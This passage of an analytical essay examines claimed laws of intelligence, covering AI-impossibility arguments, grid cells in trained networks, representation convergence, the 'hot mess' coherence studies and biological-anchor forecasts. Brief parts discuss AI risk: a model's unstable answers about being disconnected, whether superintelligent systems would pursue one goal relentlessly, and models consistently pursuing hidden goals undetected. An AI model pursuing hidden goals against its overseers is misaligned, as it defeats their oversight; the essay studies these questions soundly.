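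Minsky called these arguments "very weak" and thought they might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution. The argument about arithmetic is more convincing, but it depends on which processes count as simple. Chater and Vitányi explain that the shortest program for a task has the same length in any general-purpose programming language, give or take a constant. That constant hardly matters for enormous programs, but it could exceed the size of the tiny machines on Minsky's list. With different notation, the first interesting machines might have done something else. It is also unclear whether evolution produces mental processes in anything like this order.

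The argument from scarcity has a larger gap. It shows that a mind must simplify the world somehow, but not that it must use objects, causes and goals like ours. Minsky admitted he had no proof that every problem-solver must work by reducing hard problems to easier ones, and relied on the lack of any comparably powerful idea. Someone who had seen only birds could have argued in the same way that flight requires flapping. Since Minsky wrote, neural networks have learned to solve many kinds of problem without programmers giving them symbols for objects or goals. Experiments are needed to determine whether they develop something equivalent during training, and networks trained on human language are not a clean test of what aliens would do.

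### Whether real systems meet the conditions

A theorem about agents applies only to crows or robots that satisfy its premises. Some premises of the world-model theorem are clearly false of the everyday world. It assumes that every state can be reached from every other, but a dead animal can't come back to life and a broken egg stays broken. The theorem also involves unusual goals, such as pushing a door 100 times and making it open no more than 70 times. No one has tested a crow on such a goal, and a person might fail at it by losing count.

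The theorem's conclusion may hold even when its premise doesn't. *General agents contain world models* reports a test in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. But a simplified version of the recovery method found the environment's probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the conclusion to hold, though the test environment was very small. According to the paper, many other sets of tasks would probably support a similar proof, so the door-pushing goals may not be essential.

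Another suggestion in *General agents contain world models* depends more on its premises. Some researchers think that social life or uncertain food supplies drove the evolution of abilities such as planning and imagination. The paper suggests that simpler pressures could have been enough. If an animal had to achieve varied goals at the first attempt, perhaps because failure would kill it, it would need a world model, which could also support those abilities. But the theorem doesn't show that natural selection often produces such animals. Many animals survive with a few inborn routines, and Minsky notes that an oriole could not learn to build its nest without the machinery it inherits.

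The theorem also implies that if no agent could learn an accurate model of some part of the world, none could reliably achieve long goals there, however intelligent it was. An agent would have to learn as it went along, and could do so only as fast as it could act and see the results. This limit would apply to both machines and animals, but only where the world is too unpredictable to model, which is hard to establish in advance.

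Engineers can at least measure whether a machine meets the condition about competence. They can give it varied goals, make the goals longer and record how often it succeeds, even if they don't understand how it works. Each success on longer goals is evidence that the machine has learned more about its environment. Biologists have a harder task, because an animal may fail a test that doesn't suit it, as the elephants did.

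## Arguments that only living things can be intelligent

The claim that every generally intelligent system is a living organism implies that engineers cannot build one that isn't alive. By contrast, the proof that versatile agents contain world models covers machines as well as animals.

The weakest argument that only living things can be intelligent is that every general intelligence before computers was alive. All of them also breathed oxygen and had mothers, but hardly anyone thinks intelligence requires a mother. Solé and Seoane consider much the same animals and leave open whether engineers could create minds unlike any that evolved. Defenders of the claim therefore need to explain why intelligence would require life. Roli and colleagues look for an explanation in what organisms do, while Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue from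 the limits of mathematical modelling.

### The argument from improvisation

Roli and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. A generally intelligent system can choose its own goals and find new ways to reach them, including new uses for objects.
2. Only a system that maintains itself has goals of its own.
3. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance.
4. An algorithm works only with the kinds of objects, properties and rules that its designers fixed in advance, explicitly or implicitly.
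5. So no algorithm can find truly new uses, and none can be generally intelligent.

They use "algorithm" to mean any process that could run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. That includes neural networks and the programs that control robots.

The second premise comes from a theory of what makes something an organism. The parts of a living cell keep one another going. Enzymes, for example, speed up the reactions the cell needs to make more enzymes. A cell also maintains and regulates its own boundary, so it can respond to its surroundings according to what is good or bad for it. Roli and colleagues think this gives even a bacterium goals, without consciousness or a nervous system. A program does not have to keep itself in existence, so in their view nothing matters to it.

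They illustrate the third premise with an engine block. It can power a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody could deduce that it can crack coconuts from its use as a paperweight, because a paperweight only has to be heavy, while a coconut cracker needs a hard corner.

For the fourth premise, Roli and colleagues compare a program's world to a set of Lego bricks. The bricks fit together in a vast number of ways, but their shapes determine all of them in advance. Someone with a cutter and sticky tape can make things that aren't among those combinations. A robot that has to open a coconut with an engine block might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But Roli and colleagues argue that it couldn't tell that this discovery matters and that pushing the block to the left does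 not. If the solution takes several such discoveries and none brings visible progress, the robot can succeed only by luck. Its designers could tell it that sharp corners break coconuts, but then the robot would not have discovered this itself.

### Whether a fixed program has a fixed set of uses

The third premise is plausible, but it applies to organisms too. No program can list every use of an engine block, and neither can a crow or a person. To match people, a machine would only need to find about as many good uses as people do. Roli and colleagues need to show that organisms can find some uses that no program could, and this doesn't follow just because nobody can list them all.

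A fixed program can also have a very large range of outputs. If it can produce any sequence of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, it has 10^80 possible outputs. One of them could suggest cracking a coconut on the corner of an engine block, even if no programmer had thought of it. In a sense this use was among the program's possibilities from the start, but so was every other use that could be described in 20 of those words. The hard part is picking out the sensible suggestions, and the number of possible outputs doesn't show that a program can't do that.

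Roli and colleagues anticipate the objection that neural networks find patterns nobody specified. They reply that designers still choose the training data and the measure of success, which implicitly limit what a network can find. But natural selection also implicitly limits what a crow can find, by shaping its senses, brain and appetites before it hatches. If such limits prevent a machine from discovering anything new, it is unclear why they don't prevent a crow from doing so.

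Roli and colleagues also claim that an algorithm's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so none of its actions come from its own history. A commenter in the forum thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objects that a language model has gigabytes of weights, the connection strengths it learned in training, as well as the text it is working on. This is a good reply to the literal claim, since two networks with different training can answer the same question differently. Roli and colleagues could say that they mean a history of self-maintenance, which a file of weights lacks, but then the argument depends on the second premise.

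### Whether goals require self-maintenance

The second premise matters to their argument because they think a system without its own goals can't tell what is relevant. But a goal that comes from someone else can also make things relevant. If someone asks a robot to open a coconut, the hardness of the engine block matters and the block's distance from the left-hand wall probably doesn't. Likewise, an engineer can intelligently solve a problem that an employer chose. So even if machines never have goals of their own, they might be able to do everything in the first premise except choose their goals.

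Levin doubts that a sharp line separates systems that have goals from systems that only seem to. Biologists disagree about whether fish, single cells or mitochondria (which were once independent organisms) have true preferences. Researchers have connected animal brains to robots and trained a dish of neurons to fly a simulated aircraft. Levin asks how many living cells a robot would need before its goals counted as real. He proposes to judge any system, whatever its origin or material, by experiments on how best to predict and influence it.

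The hybrids make it hard to draw the line, but they don't prove that there is no difference, just as dusk doesn't prove that day and night are the same. Hybrids are also less of a problem for Roli and colleagues than they might seem, because their conclusion is about algorithms. Roli and colleagues accept that engineers might get around the limits by building robots from living cells, though they warn that a machine that chose its own goals might be uncontrollable.

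### The argument from complexity

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. The second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), keeps the core argument, which Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out premise by premise. In brief:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
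2. The only way to engineer such intelligence is to emulate that system in software.
3. To emulate it, engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.

Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, counts organisms, families, stock exchanges, the climate and the Chernobyl power station after its power surge as complex, but not the solar system, a phone or Chernobyl in normal operation, because people can model those well. Smith argues that data about a complex system's past are not representative of its future, so no statistical model built from those data can predict it reliably. Since stock exchanges and the climate are not organisms, the argument would at most exclude engineered machines, not all nonliving things.

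Landgrebe and Smith count human conversation as complex too, and argue that nobody could collect enough data to train a machine for it. If there are 1,000 reasonable things to say at each turn, there are 10^24 possible conversations after eight turns. This shows that nobody can record every conversation in advance. But children learn to talk after hearing only a tiny fraction of them, so a learner must be able to use what conversations have in common.

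### Whether engineers have to copy the brain

Rapaport mainly disputes the second premise. A program can simulate what a person does by getting the same results by any method, or emulate it by getting them by the same method. Most AI researchers want the results, just as aeroplane builders wanted flight and didn't need flapping wings. Rapaport also thinks Landgrebe and Smith demand too much accuracy. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable either. Every model leaves something out, and people manage in a complex world with incomplete models.

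Landgrebe and Smith reply that they never required a perfect copy. In their view, nobody can model even a parrot that masters an unfamiliar situation without trial and error, so nobody knows how to build something with its intelligence, even approximately. This answers the complaint about accuracy, but it still assumes that engineers need to model the parrot to build something as intelligent.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that engineers can build a machine to meet a requirement only if they can predict its behaviour mathematically. Yet they also remark that there is no mathematical model of how friction slows a car's tyres, and that engineers can test machines in other ways. Landgrebe has compared the design of neural networks to alchemy, because engineers try different arrangements until one works. If engineers can make useful tyres and networks by trial and testing, the lack of a model of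 intelligence doesn't show that they can't make an intelligent machine. Evolution produced brains without using any model. Landgrebe and Smith deny that engineers could set up a comparable process, partly because nobody can model evolution mathematically, but that reason again assumes that engineers can't build what they can't model.

The philosopher Jonathan Simon objects that people deal with complex systems every day, so either they have adequate models of them or they don't need such models. Landgrebe and Smith hold that adequate models are impossible, so they have to accept that people get by without them. They say people can do this because brains are not computers. But that doesn't explain why a computer would need better models than people have in order to do as well.

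### Alternatives nobody has thought of

An argument that something can be done in only one way depends on a complete list of the alternatives. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford has argued that such lists are unreliable in fundamental science. Scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because they had ruled out every rival they could think of, and later generations have replaced it with one that nobody had considered at the time.

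Rapaport makes much the same criticism of the fourth premise. Landgrebe and Smith show at most that no *known* kind of mathematics can model a complex system well enough, but they conclude that no possible kind could. They write that computers can handle three types of mathematical logic, but Rapaport names three more, including relevance logic, which researchers at his and Smith's university had worked on for about 40 years.

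Landgrebe and Smith compare their conclusion to the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof supposes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction, so it excludes even programs that nobody has thought of yet. Landgrebe and Smith have no proof of this kind. They argue instead that a solution would take a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled one out. Rapaport replies that prehistoric hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either. Landgrebe and Smith also suggest that human biology limits mathematics to describing regularities. That would be an obstacle if true, but it is a conjecture about human brains.

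Stanford's point doesn't show that an alternative exists. Someone could argue that nobody has thought of the right perpetual motion machine yet, and physicists would still be right to reject that argument, because conservation of energy applies even to designs nobody has imagined.

This criticism applies less to Roli and colleagues because their argument is meant to cover every algorithm. But one step in it also works by elimination. They say that deduction, induction and abduction (inferring a likely explanation) can only use categories that a system already has. They conclude that organisms, which find new features of the world, must do so by a further process of making meaning, which algorithms lack. This leaves out the possibility that a program could form new categories by computation. Neural networks do at least something like this when training gives them internal features that nobody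 specified.

### What machines have since done

Roli and colleagues use mathematics as an example of thought that, in their view, algorithms do not capture. They quote Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, comparing his work to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch. They conclude that such an insight "is not algorithmic."

AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Computers have checked some of the proofs line by line, so we can know that a machine found a proof without judging whether it had an insight. These results refute the idea that important mathematical discoveries are beyond algorithms, though Wiles's own insight could still have been something other than computation.

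In 2022 Roli and colleagues said that a chess program's surprising moves are only combinatorics, and they could say the same of a machine's proofs. That would be true in the sense that a program could in principle list every possible string of symbols and check whether each one is a formal proof. But with 50 symbols there are about 10^1699 strings of length 1,000, too many for any computer to search, so a machine that finds a proof has to be good at choosing where to look. If this kind of search also counts as combinatorics, then we can't use the label to predict what machines will be unable to do.

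In November 2024, Smith wrote that the book's arguments had not changed since ChatGPT, and expected the personal and unspoken side of science to "defeat the AI models." AI systems have since found new results in mathematics, theoretical computer science and cryptography, so the prediction was wrong at least for those fields. But Smith was also thinking of skills that proving a theorem hardly tests, such as noticing a slight mismatch between two streams of data or judging which colleagues' results to trust.

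Smith also listed tasks at which AI had not succeeded and, in Smith's view, never would, including settling disputes, managing a company, reading medical scans and anything creative. Hospitals were already using AI to help radiologists read mammograms, so the list was too pessimistic about scans. Smith also cites a bet that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk, which includes better tests of the argument, such as babysitting in an unfamiliar home and driving off-road without a map. These tasks require practical skill in surroundings that keep changing, and success in mathematics is only weak evidence that a machine could do them.

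Language is the most awkward case for Landgrebe and Smith. According to Rapaport, their book treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for general AI, and the 2025 edition still has a chapter on why machines will not master language. Yet Smith's 2024 paper includes producing and interpreting language among the few intellectual tasks that machines can already do. The two positions are compatible only if mastering language requires more than producing and interpreting it. Landgrebe and Smith do say that chatbots can't sustain a conversation that meets people's more demanding psychological needs, but this claim is much narrower than saying machines can't converse, and it would be harder to test.

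### Agency and understanding

Other parts of these arguments concern knowledge, will and agency rather than performance. Landgrebe and Smith say that language models know nothing and that computers can never have a will. Jaeger said in 2024 that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and will not become proper agents. A correct proof doesn't settle whether the machine that found it understood the theorem or wanted to prove it.

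Roli and colleagues consider the objection that nobody may be able to tell real agency from a sophisticated imitation. They reply that their theory explains more than one that treats organisms as devices for turning inputs into outputs, because it covers how organisms maintain and repair themselves as well as why they pursue goals. They admit that nobody has yet tested these basic abilities in a laboratory. This reply may be a good reason for biologists to use the theory, but it does not show that a machine without agency would have to fail at any particular task.

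The argument also depends partly on how intelligence is defined. Landgrebe and Smith favour the philosopher Max Scheler's account, in which a living organism responds suddenly and appropriately to a new situation without trial and error. If only an organism can meet this definition, the claim that only living things can be intelligent is true by stipulation, and machines could still learn to do everything people do.

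Landgrebe and Smith offer their argument as a reason not to fear AI, saying that no machine could will a takeover of human society. But a chess program can beat a person without wanting to win, so the lack of a will would not by itself make a capable machine harmless.

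## Artificial systems as additional cases

A machine without a will or understanding can still be evidence about intelligence in general, because the working definition requires only that a system reach goals across varied environments. AI systems are also the only observed cases that don't share an ancestor with the rest, but many have designs inspired by brains and were trained on human writing, so they are less independent of us than an intelligent alien would be.

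### How much a copy can confirm

Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to a law that every intelligent system has some feature, and then finds the feature in a machine. If the law is false, a machine developed independently of humans might still have a 20% chance of having the feature, while one built or trained to resemble humans might have an 80% chance. Finding the feature would then raise the law's probability to 83% in the first case but only to 56% in the second. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a machine sharing a feature with humans is usually weak evidence for such a law.

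If the machine lacks the feature, the law is false in either case, provided that the machine counts as intelligent.

How independent a machine is as a case also depends on the feature being compared. Powell and Mariscal's test for eyes applies here. A shared inheritance matters only if it helps explain the specific resemblance. If a language model sorts animals into the same categories as people, human writing is the obvious explanation. Human writing would be a much worse explanation if a network that had never seen text developed the same pattern of activity found in part of a rat's brain.

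### Grid cells in trained networks

In 2018 researchers reported a result of this kind involving grid cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that each fire when the animal is at any of many spots forming a triangular lattice across the floor. Neuroscientists think grid cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements, as people do when they cross a dark room.

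Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a network on simulated paths like those of rodents foraging in a square arena 2.2 metres across. From a known starting position, the network used its speed and turns to estimate its position and heading. After training, its position estimate was off by an average of 16 centimetres at the end of a 15-second path, compared with 91 centimetres for an untrained network. Of the 512 units in one layer, 129 had become grid-like. Their lattices came in three main sizes, each about 1.5 times the next smallest, a ratio within the range found in rodents. Across 100 retrainings, an average of 23% of the units became grid-like. The team also built the network into an agent that found goals in virtual mazes more often than an expert human did.

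The engineers borrowed a lot from biology, so their result is weaker evidence that other navigators would use the same solution than an independent discovery would have been. DeepMind (2018), the company behind the research, said the work fit its philosophy that AI algorithms can approximate elements of the brain. The researchers trained the network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells, two other kinds of neuron that rodents have. The grid-like units appeared only when the researchers used a technique such as randomly silencing half of the layer's units at each step.

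In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings to test how much such choices mattered. Their method favoured the original claim, because they concentrated on settings that had produced grids before and counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit looked grid-like. Most of the networks learned to track their position to within 10 centimetres, but few had any grid-like units.

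Whether grids appeared depended mainly on how the network had to output its position. They didn't appear when it output coordinates, or when each output unit was most active around one spot. They appeared when each output unit was also suppressed in a ring around its spot, which doesn't happen in real place cells. Even then, the networks developed lattices of only one size, which depended on a width the programmers had chosen. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the hexagonal patterns in Banino's network indistinguishable from smoothed noise.

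Thousands of artificial neural networks performed path integration without grid cells, so path integration doesn't require them. A general law, inferred from mammals, that every system with this ability has grid cells would therefore be false, not just less well supported.

Newer networks suggest a narrower claim that may survive: grids are a good solution when a system has to represent position efficiently as well as track it. A review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), describes networks with both requirements. The demand for efficiency produces hexagonal grids that point in different directions, and path integration then lines them up, as in a real group of grid cells. However, the researchers knew which pattern they wanted and could adjust the problem until it appeared. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory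 for the Origin of Grid Cells*, also concluded that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. It would be more impressive if a network developed an unfamiliar pattern and neuroscientists then found it in animals.

### Whether different networks converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader regularity, the Platonic representation hypothesis. A neural network represents each input as lists of numbers. According to the hypothesis, as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks learned from different kinds of data. If reality causes this convergence, it might also occur in brains and alien minds.

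A common test of convergence uses pictures paired with captions. For each picture, researchers might list the ten others that a vision network represents most similarly, and for its caption, the ten others that a language network represents most similarly. They count how many pairs appear on both lists. Huh and colleagues found that this overlap grew as models became more capable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the representations are converging towards.

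Part of the apparent convergence may come from the way researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some measures give higher scores to networks that represent each input with more numbers, even when the networks are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances to score high by luck. Both effects could make larger networks seem to converge when they don't.

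To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, repeated the whole procedure, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The networks were still similar in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

The correction may remove some real convergence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that for one family of language models it turned a clear rise in similarity with size into a clear fall. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the correction did not reverse the trend, so they consider the question of overall convergence open. They also think recent studies disagree partly because the studies test for different things. For example, if the distances between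 items in one network were the cubes of those in another, every item would have the same neighbours in both networks, but the distances would be very different. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that networks converge on such relations between items, not on distances.

Even if networks do converge, they may do so because of something they share other than the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models before and after training, on a scale where 1 means the same structure. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. Untrained models have learned nothing, so a shared design can produce a high score by itself. The paper concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared designs and data. That is plausible but doesn't follow from the two scores, because training could remove accidental similarities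 while creating meaningful ones. Gröger and colleagues also found that this measure, among others, is sensitive to a network's width.

The training data are also a problem for comparisons between vision and language networks. People choose what to photograph and what to say about it, so two networks could converge because both have learned what interests people. Such convergence is some evidence about what other networks trained on human data will do, but much weaker evidence about an octopus, which doesn't learn from human data.

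### Abilities that come apart

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that an AI system that can do something hard may not be able to do the easier things that go with it in humans, though people tend to assume it can. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours, and "strange" to the extent that it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways we don't expect.

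In people, success at the puzzles in IQ tests may go with a wider set of abilities, which is why the tests are used. Language models were already scoring above the human average on these tests when they still had trouble with tasks as basic as counting. The link between the puzzles and the other abilities therefore holds at best for humans, and the same test doesn't measure the same thing in a machine.

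Image classifiers show the same kind of mismatch within a single task. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a network that labels most pictures correctly mislabels the altered one. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the networks were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, although critics had taken such mistakes as proof that the networks hadn't learned the concepts at all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which people don't treat as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

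People who can solve hard science problems usually give fairly stable answers to simple questions about what they want. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model in mid-2025, a multiple-choice question about being disconnected. Over 30 attempts, it switched between two answers almost every time. They picked this question because it was among the most variable, and the model, unlike a person, had no memory of its earlier attempts. Still, the result shows that competence at difficult tasks doesn't guarantee stable answers about oneself.

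A single system that has one ability but lacks another shows that the first doesn't guarantee the second. This holds even though newer models may overcome any particular weakness, and some of the failures that Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention come from old chatbots.

Uneven profiles also make it hard to say which of two systems is more intelligent. Suppose one scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in handling objects, and another scores 60 in both. They tie if the two skills count equally. If mathematics counts for 60% of the total, the first wins by 66 to 60, and if it counts for 40%, the second wins by 60 to 54. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that any way of placing all intelligent systems on one scale is arbitrary. That is a problem for any claimed law about what happens as systems become "more intelligent".

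### A survey of intelligence and coherence

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a law that coherence tends to fall as intelligence rises. A system is coherent if all its behaviour serves one consistent set of goals, and some arguments about AI risk assume that a highly intelligent machine would be very coherent. Humans are more intelligent than other animals, yet they often undermine their own plans, and Sohl-Dickstein suspected that this was part of a general pattern.

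To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein asked four people to list AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions, which gave 60 entries. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The rankers saw the entries in random order and didn't know the hypothesis. They were researchers in neuroscience, machine learning or both, and they all knew Sohl-Dickstein.

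Within each category, the more intelligent one group ranked an entry, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. Sohl-Dickstein called this the hot mess theory of intelligence and inferred that a superintelligent machine was unlikely to pursue a single wrong goal relentlessly, but described the survey as a pilot whose results were only suggestive.

The inference extends from 60 observed cases to a kind of machine nobody had built. Far fewer than 60 of the cases are independent, since institutions consist of people, AI models share designs and training data, and species share ancestors. The survey also recorded opinions rather than behaviour. The rankers largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, which suggests they understood the coherence question differently.

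The raters may have been judging simplicity. The instructions asked how well a single fixed goal could explain an entry's behaviour, and simple behaviour is easy to explain in almost any terms. A thermostat looks perfectly coherent because it does so few things that could conflict. It will also keep heating a room with the window open, but people attribute that to a lack of ability, whereas they would call a person who did the same muddled.

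The way people made the lists could also create the pattern. Suppose half of all institutions are intelligent and, independently, half are coherent. If those with neither quality fail before anyone hears of them, all the unintelligent institutions on a list of well-known ones will be coherent, but only half of the intelligent ones will be. This explanation works less well for animals, which don't need either quality to be well known.

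Even a real decline in coherence wouldn't make a powerful system safe. A person may be less coherent than an amoeba but can still kill millions of amoebas by cleaning a sink. To reduce AI risk, coherence would have to fall fast enough to cancel the gain in ability, and rankings can't show how fast coherence falls.

### Measuring the errors of AI models

Hägele and colleagues, who included Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave AI models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

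error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. The researchers defined error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures are entirely inconsistent.

One of their tasks was to fix faults in real software, which they scored by whether the result passed a set of automatic tests. For a single test, their formula gives these values:

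| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model whose pass rate rises from 10% to 90% becomes far more reliable but, by this measure, far more incoherent. The relation is looser over many tests, because a test that the model always passes adds nothing to either part of the error. Still, the measure clearly differs from what the rankers in the survey had in mind.

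The main experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software faults and questions about safety. Hägele and colleagues describe as their most robust finding that variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer attempts. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts, but agents in the real world often can't do this because they can't undo their actions.

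The results for model size don't support a simple law. As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose noisily on the hardest ones. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 models were an exception on the hardest general-knowledge questions. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of their remaining error was inconsistent.

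The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objected that the paper's first version emphasised the few cases in which larger models were more incoherent, although coherence stayed the same or improved in most experiments. Larger Gemma 3 models, for example, had lower error-incoherence on four of the five groups of questions. The post also argued that the imitation experiment reveals little about goals, because the small networks' consistent errors came from a lack of ability rather than from aiming at the wrong thing.

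Its main objection was to the word "incoherence". A model with a tiny error, nearly all of it variance, would count as highly incoherent even if it almost always achieved its goal, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as coherent. One of the researchers replied that the term had caused confusion, that they had studied only how consistent errors are across attempts, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" and says that the effect of model size depends on the experiment.

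The revised paper still argues that very few of all possible dynamical systems (systems that change over time according to fixed rules) act as optimisers of a fixed goal, so people should not expect AI to become one without considerable effort. This is a counting argument like Yudkowsky's, and it has the same gap. The forum post answers it with a passage by Claude Opus 4.5, which points out that engineers have built systems that produce grammatical English, though these are just as rare among all possible systems. AI companies select systems deliberately, and they are trying hard to make models that can stick to a task for a long time because such models are more useful.

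The tests also couldn't have detected a model that consistently pursued a hidden goal. The researchers needed tasks with a known right answer to measure bias, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can say about open-ended goals. Varied behaviour can serve a constant goal, as when a chess player changes openings to surprise an opponent.

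## Brains and evolution as yardsticks for dating AI

Forecasters have also used brains and evolution to estimate when machines will match people. They start with a biological anchor, which is a quantity from biology such as the number of operations a brain performs in a second, and assume an AI system will need about that much computation. They then work out when people will be able to afford it. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation on two numbers, such as a multiplication.

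Suppose that AI needs R operations, that the most anyone can currently afford is C, and that the affordable amount grows by a factor of g every year. The wait in years is then

log(R/C) / log(g).

If computing power doubles every year, an estimate of R that is ten times too high delays the predicted date by only about 3.3 years. A forecaster can therefore be quite wrong about brains and still get roughly the right date, but only if brains are a guide to what machines need.

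### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec made a forecast of this kind in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. Yudkowsky (2021) retells it as an imagined debate in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Moravec started from the retina, because researchers understood its computations better than those of any other part of the brain, and concluded that the whole brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive around the same time.

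The hardware forecast was very good, since supercomputers reached the predicted computing power in 2008, but the AI forecast failed. In the debate, the imagined Moravec argues that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move the date by only about seven years. That is right if computing power nearly doubles every year, but human-level AI had not arrived by the later date, 2017, either.

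A computer as fast as a brain does nothing intelligent until someone writes or trains the right program. Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run such a program, but did not include the work of developing it.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

One way to find such a program would be to repeat the process that produced human minds. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do this in a year. They counted neurons instead of animals, because testing a simulated creature would mean simulating its brain. There are about 10^19 insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly (10^5), they have about 10^24 neurons in total. Multiplying by ten to account for all other animals gives 10^25. Before farming, all the humans alive had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them, so they hardly affect the total.

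Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To fit a billion years into one, the computer would have to run a billion times faster than life, and the speed this requires depends on how detailed the simulated neurons are:

| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per simulated second | Speed needed (operations a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
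| Very simple model of one neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic model | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Model of a neuron's many separate parts | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that rerunning evolution would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations a second. Their inputs support the upper figure, but the lower one should be 10^34. A figure of 10^31 would allow each simulated neuron only one operation every 1,000 seconds. The error doesn't affect their conclusion that rerunning evolution was out of reach. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10^16 operations a second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that pace, reaching 10^31 would take about 100 years and reaching 10^34 about 120.

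The estimate is a much weaker guide to what engineers would need. Natural selection had no goal of producing intelligence. Much of it acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept arising. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they had no good way to choose between these figures. Starting from 10^34, a reduction of 5 orders leaves a speed ten trillion times that of the 2012 supercomputer, while a reduction of 25 leaves 10^9, which a cheap laptop could exceed. The estimate also omits the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, and it assumes that evolution was not extraordinarily lucky.

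### Cotra's six anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to somewhere near 30%. Each anchor is an estimate of how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra combined several anchors into one forecast, weighting each by how likely it seemed to be right.

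| Anchor | Main assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes a large multiple of what a brain computes by age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized network that gets feedback after about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
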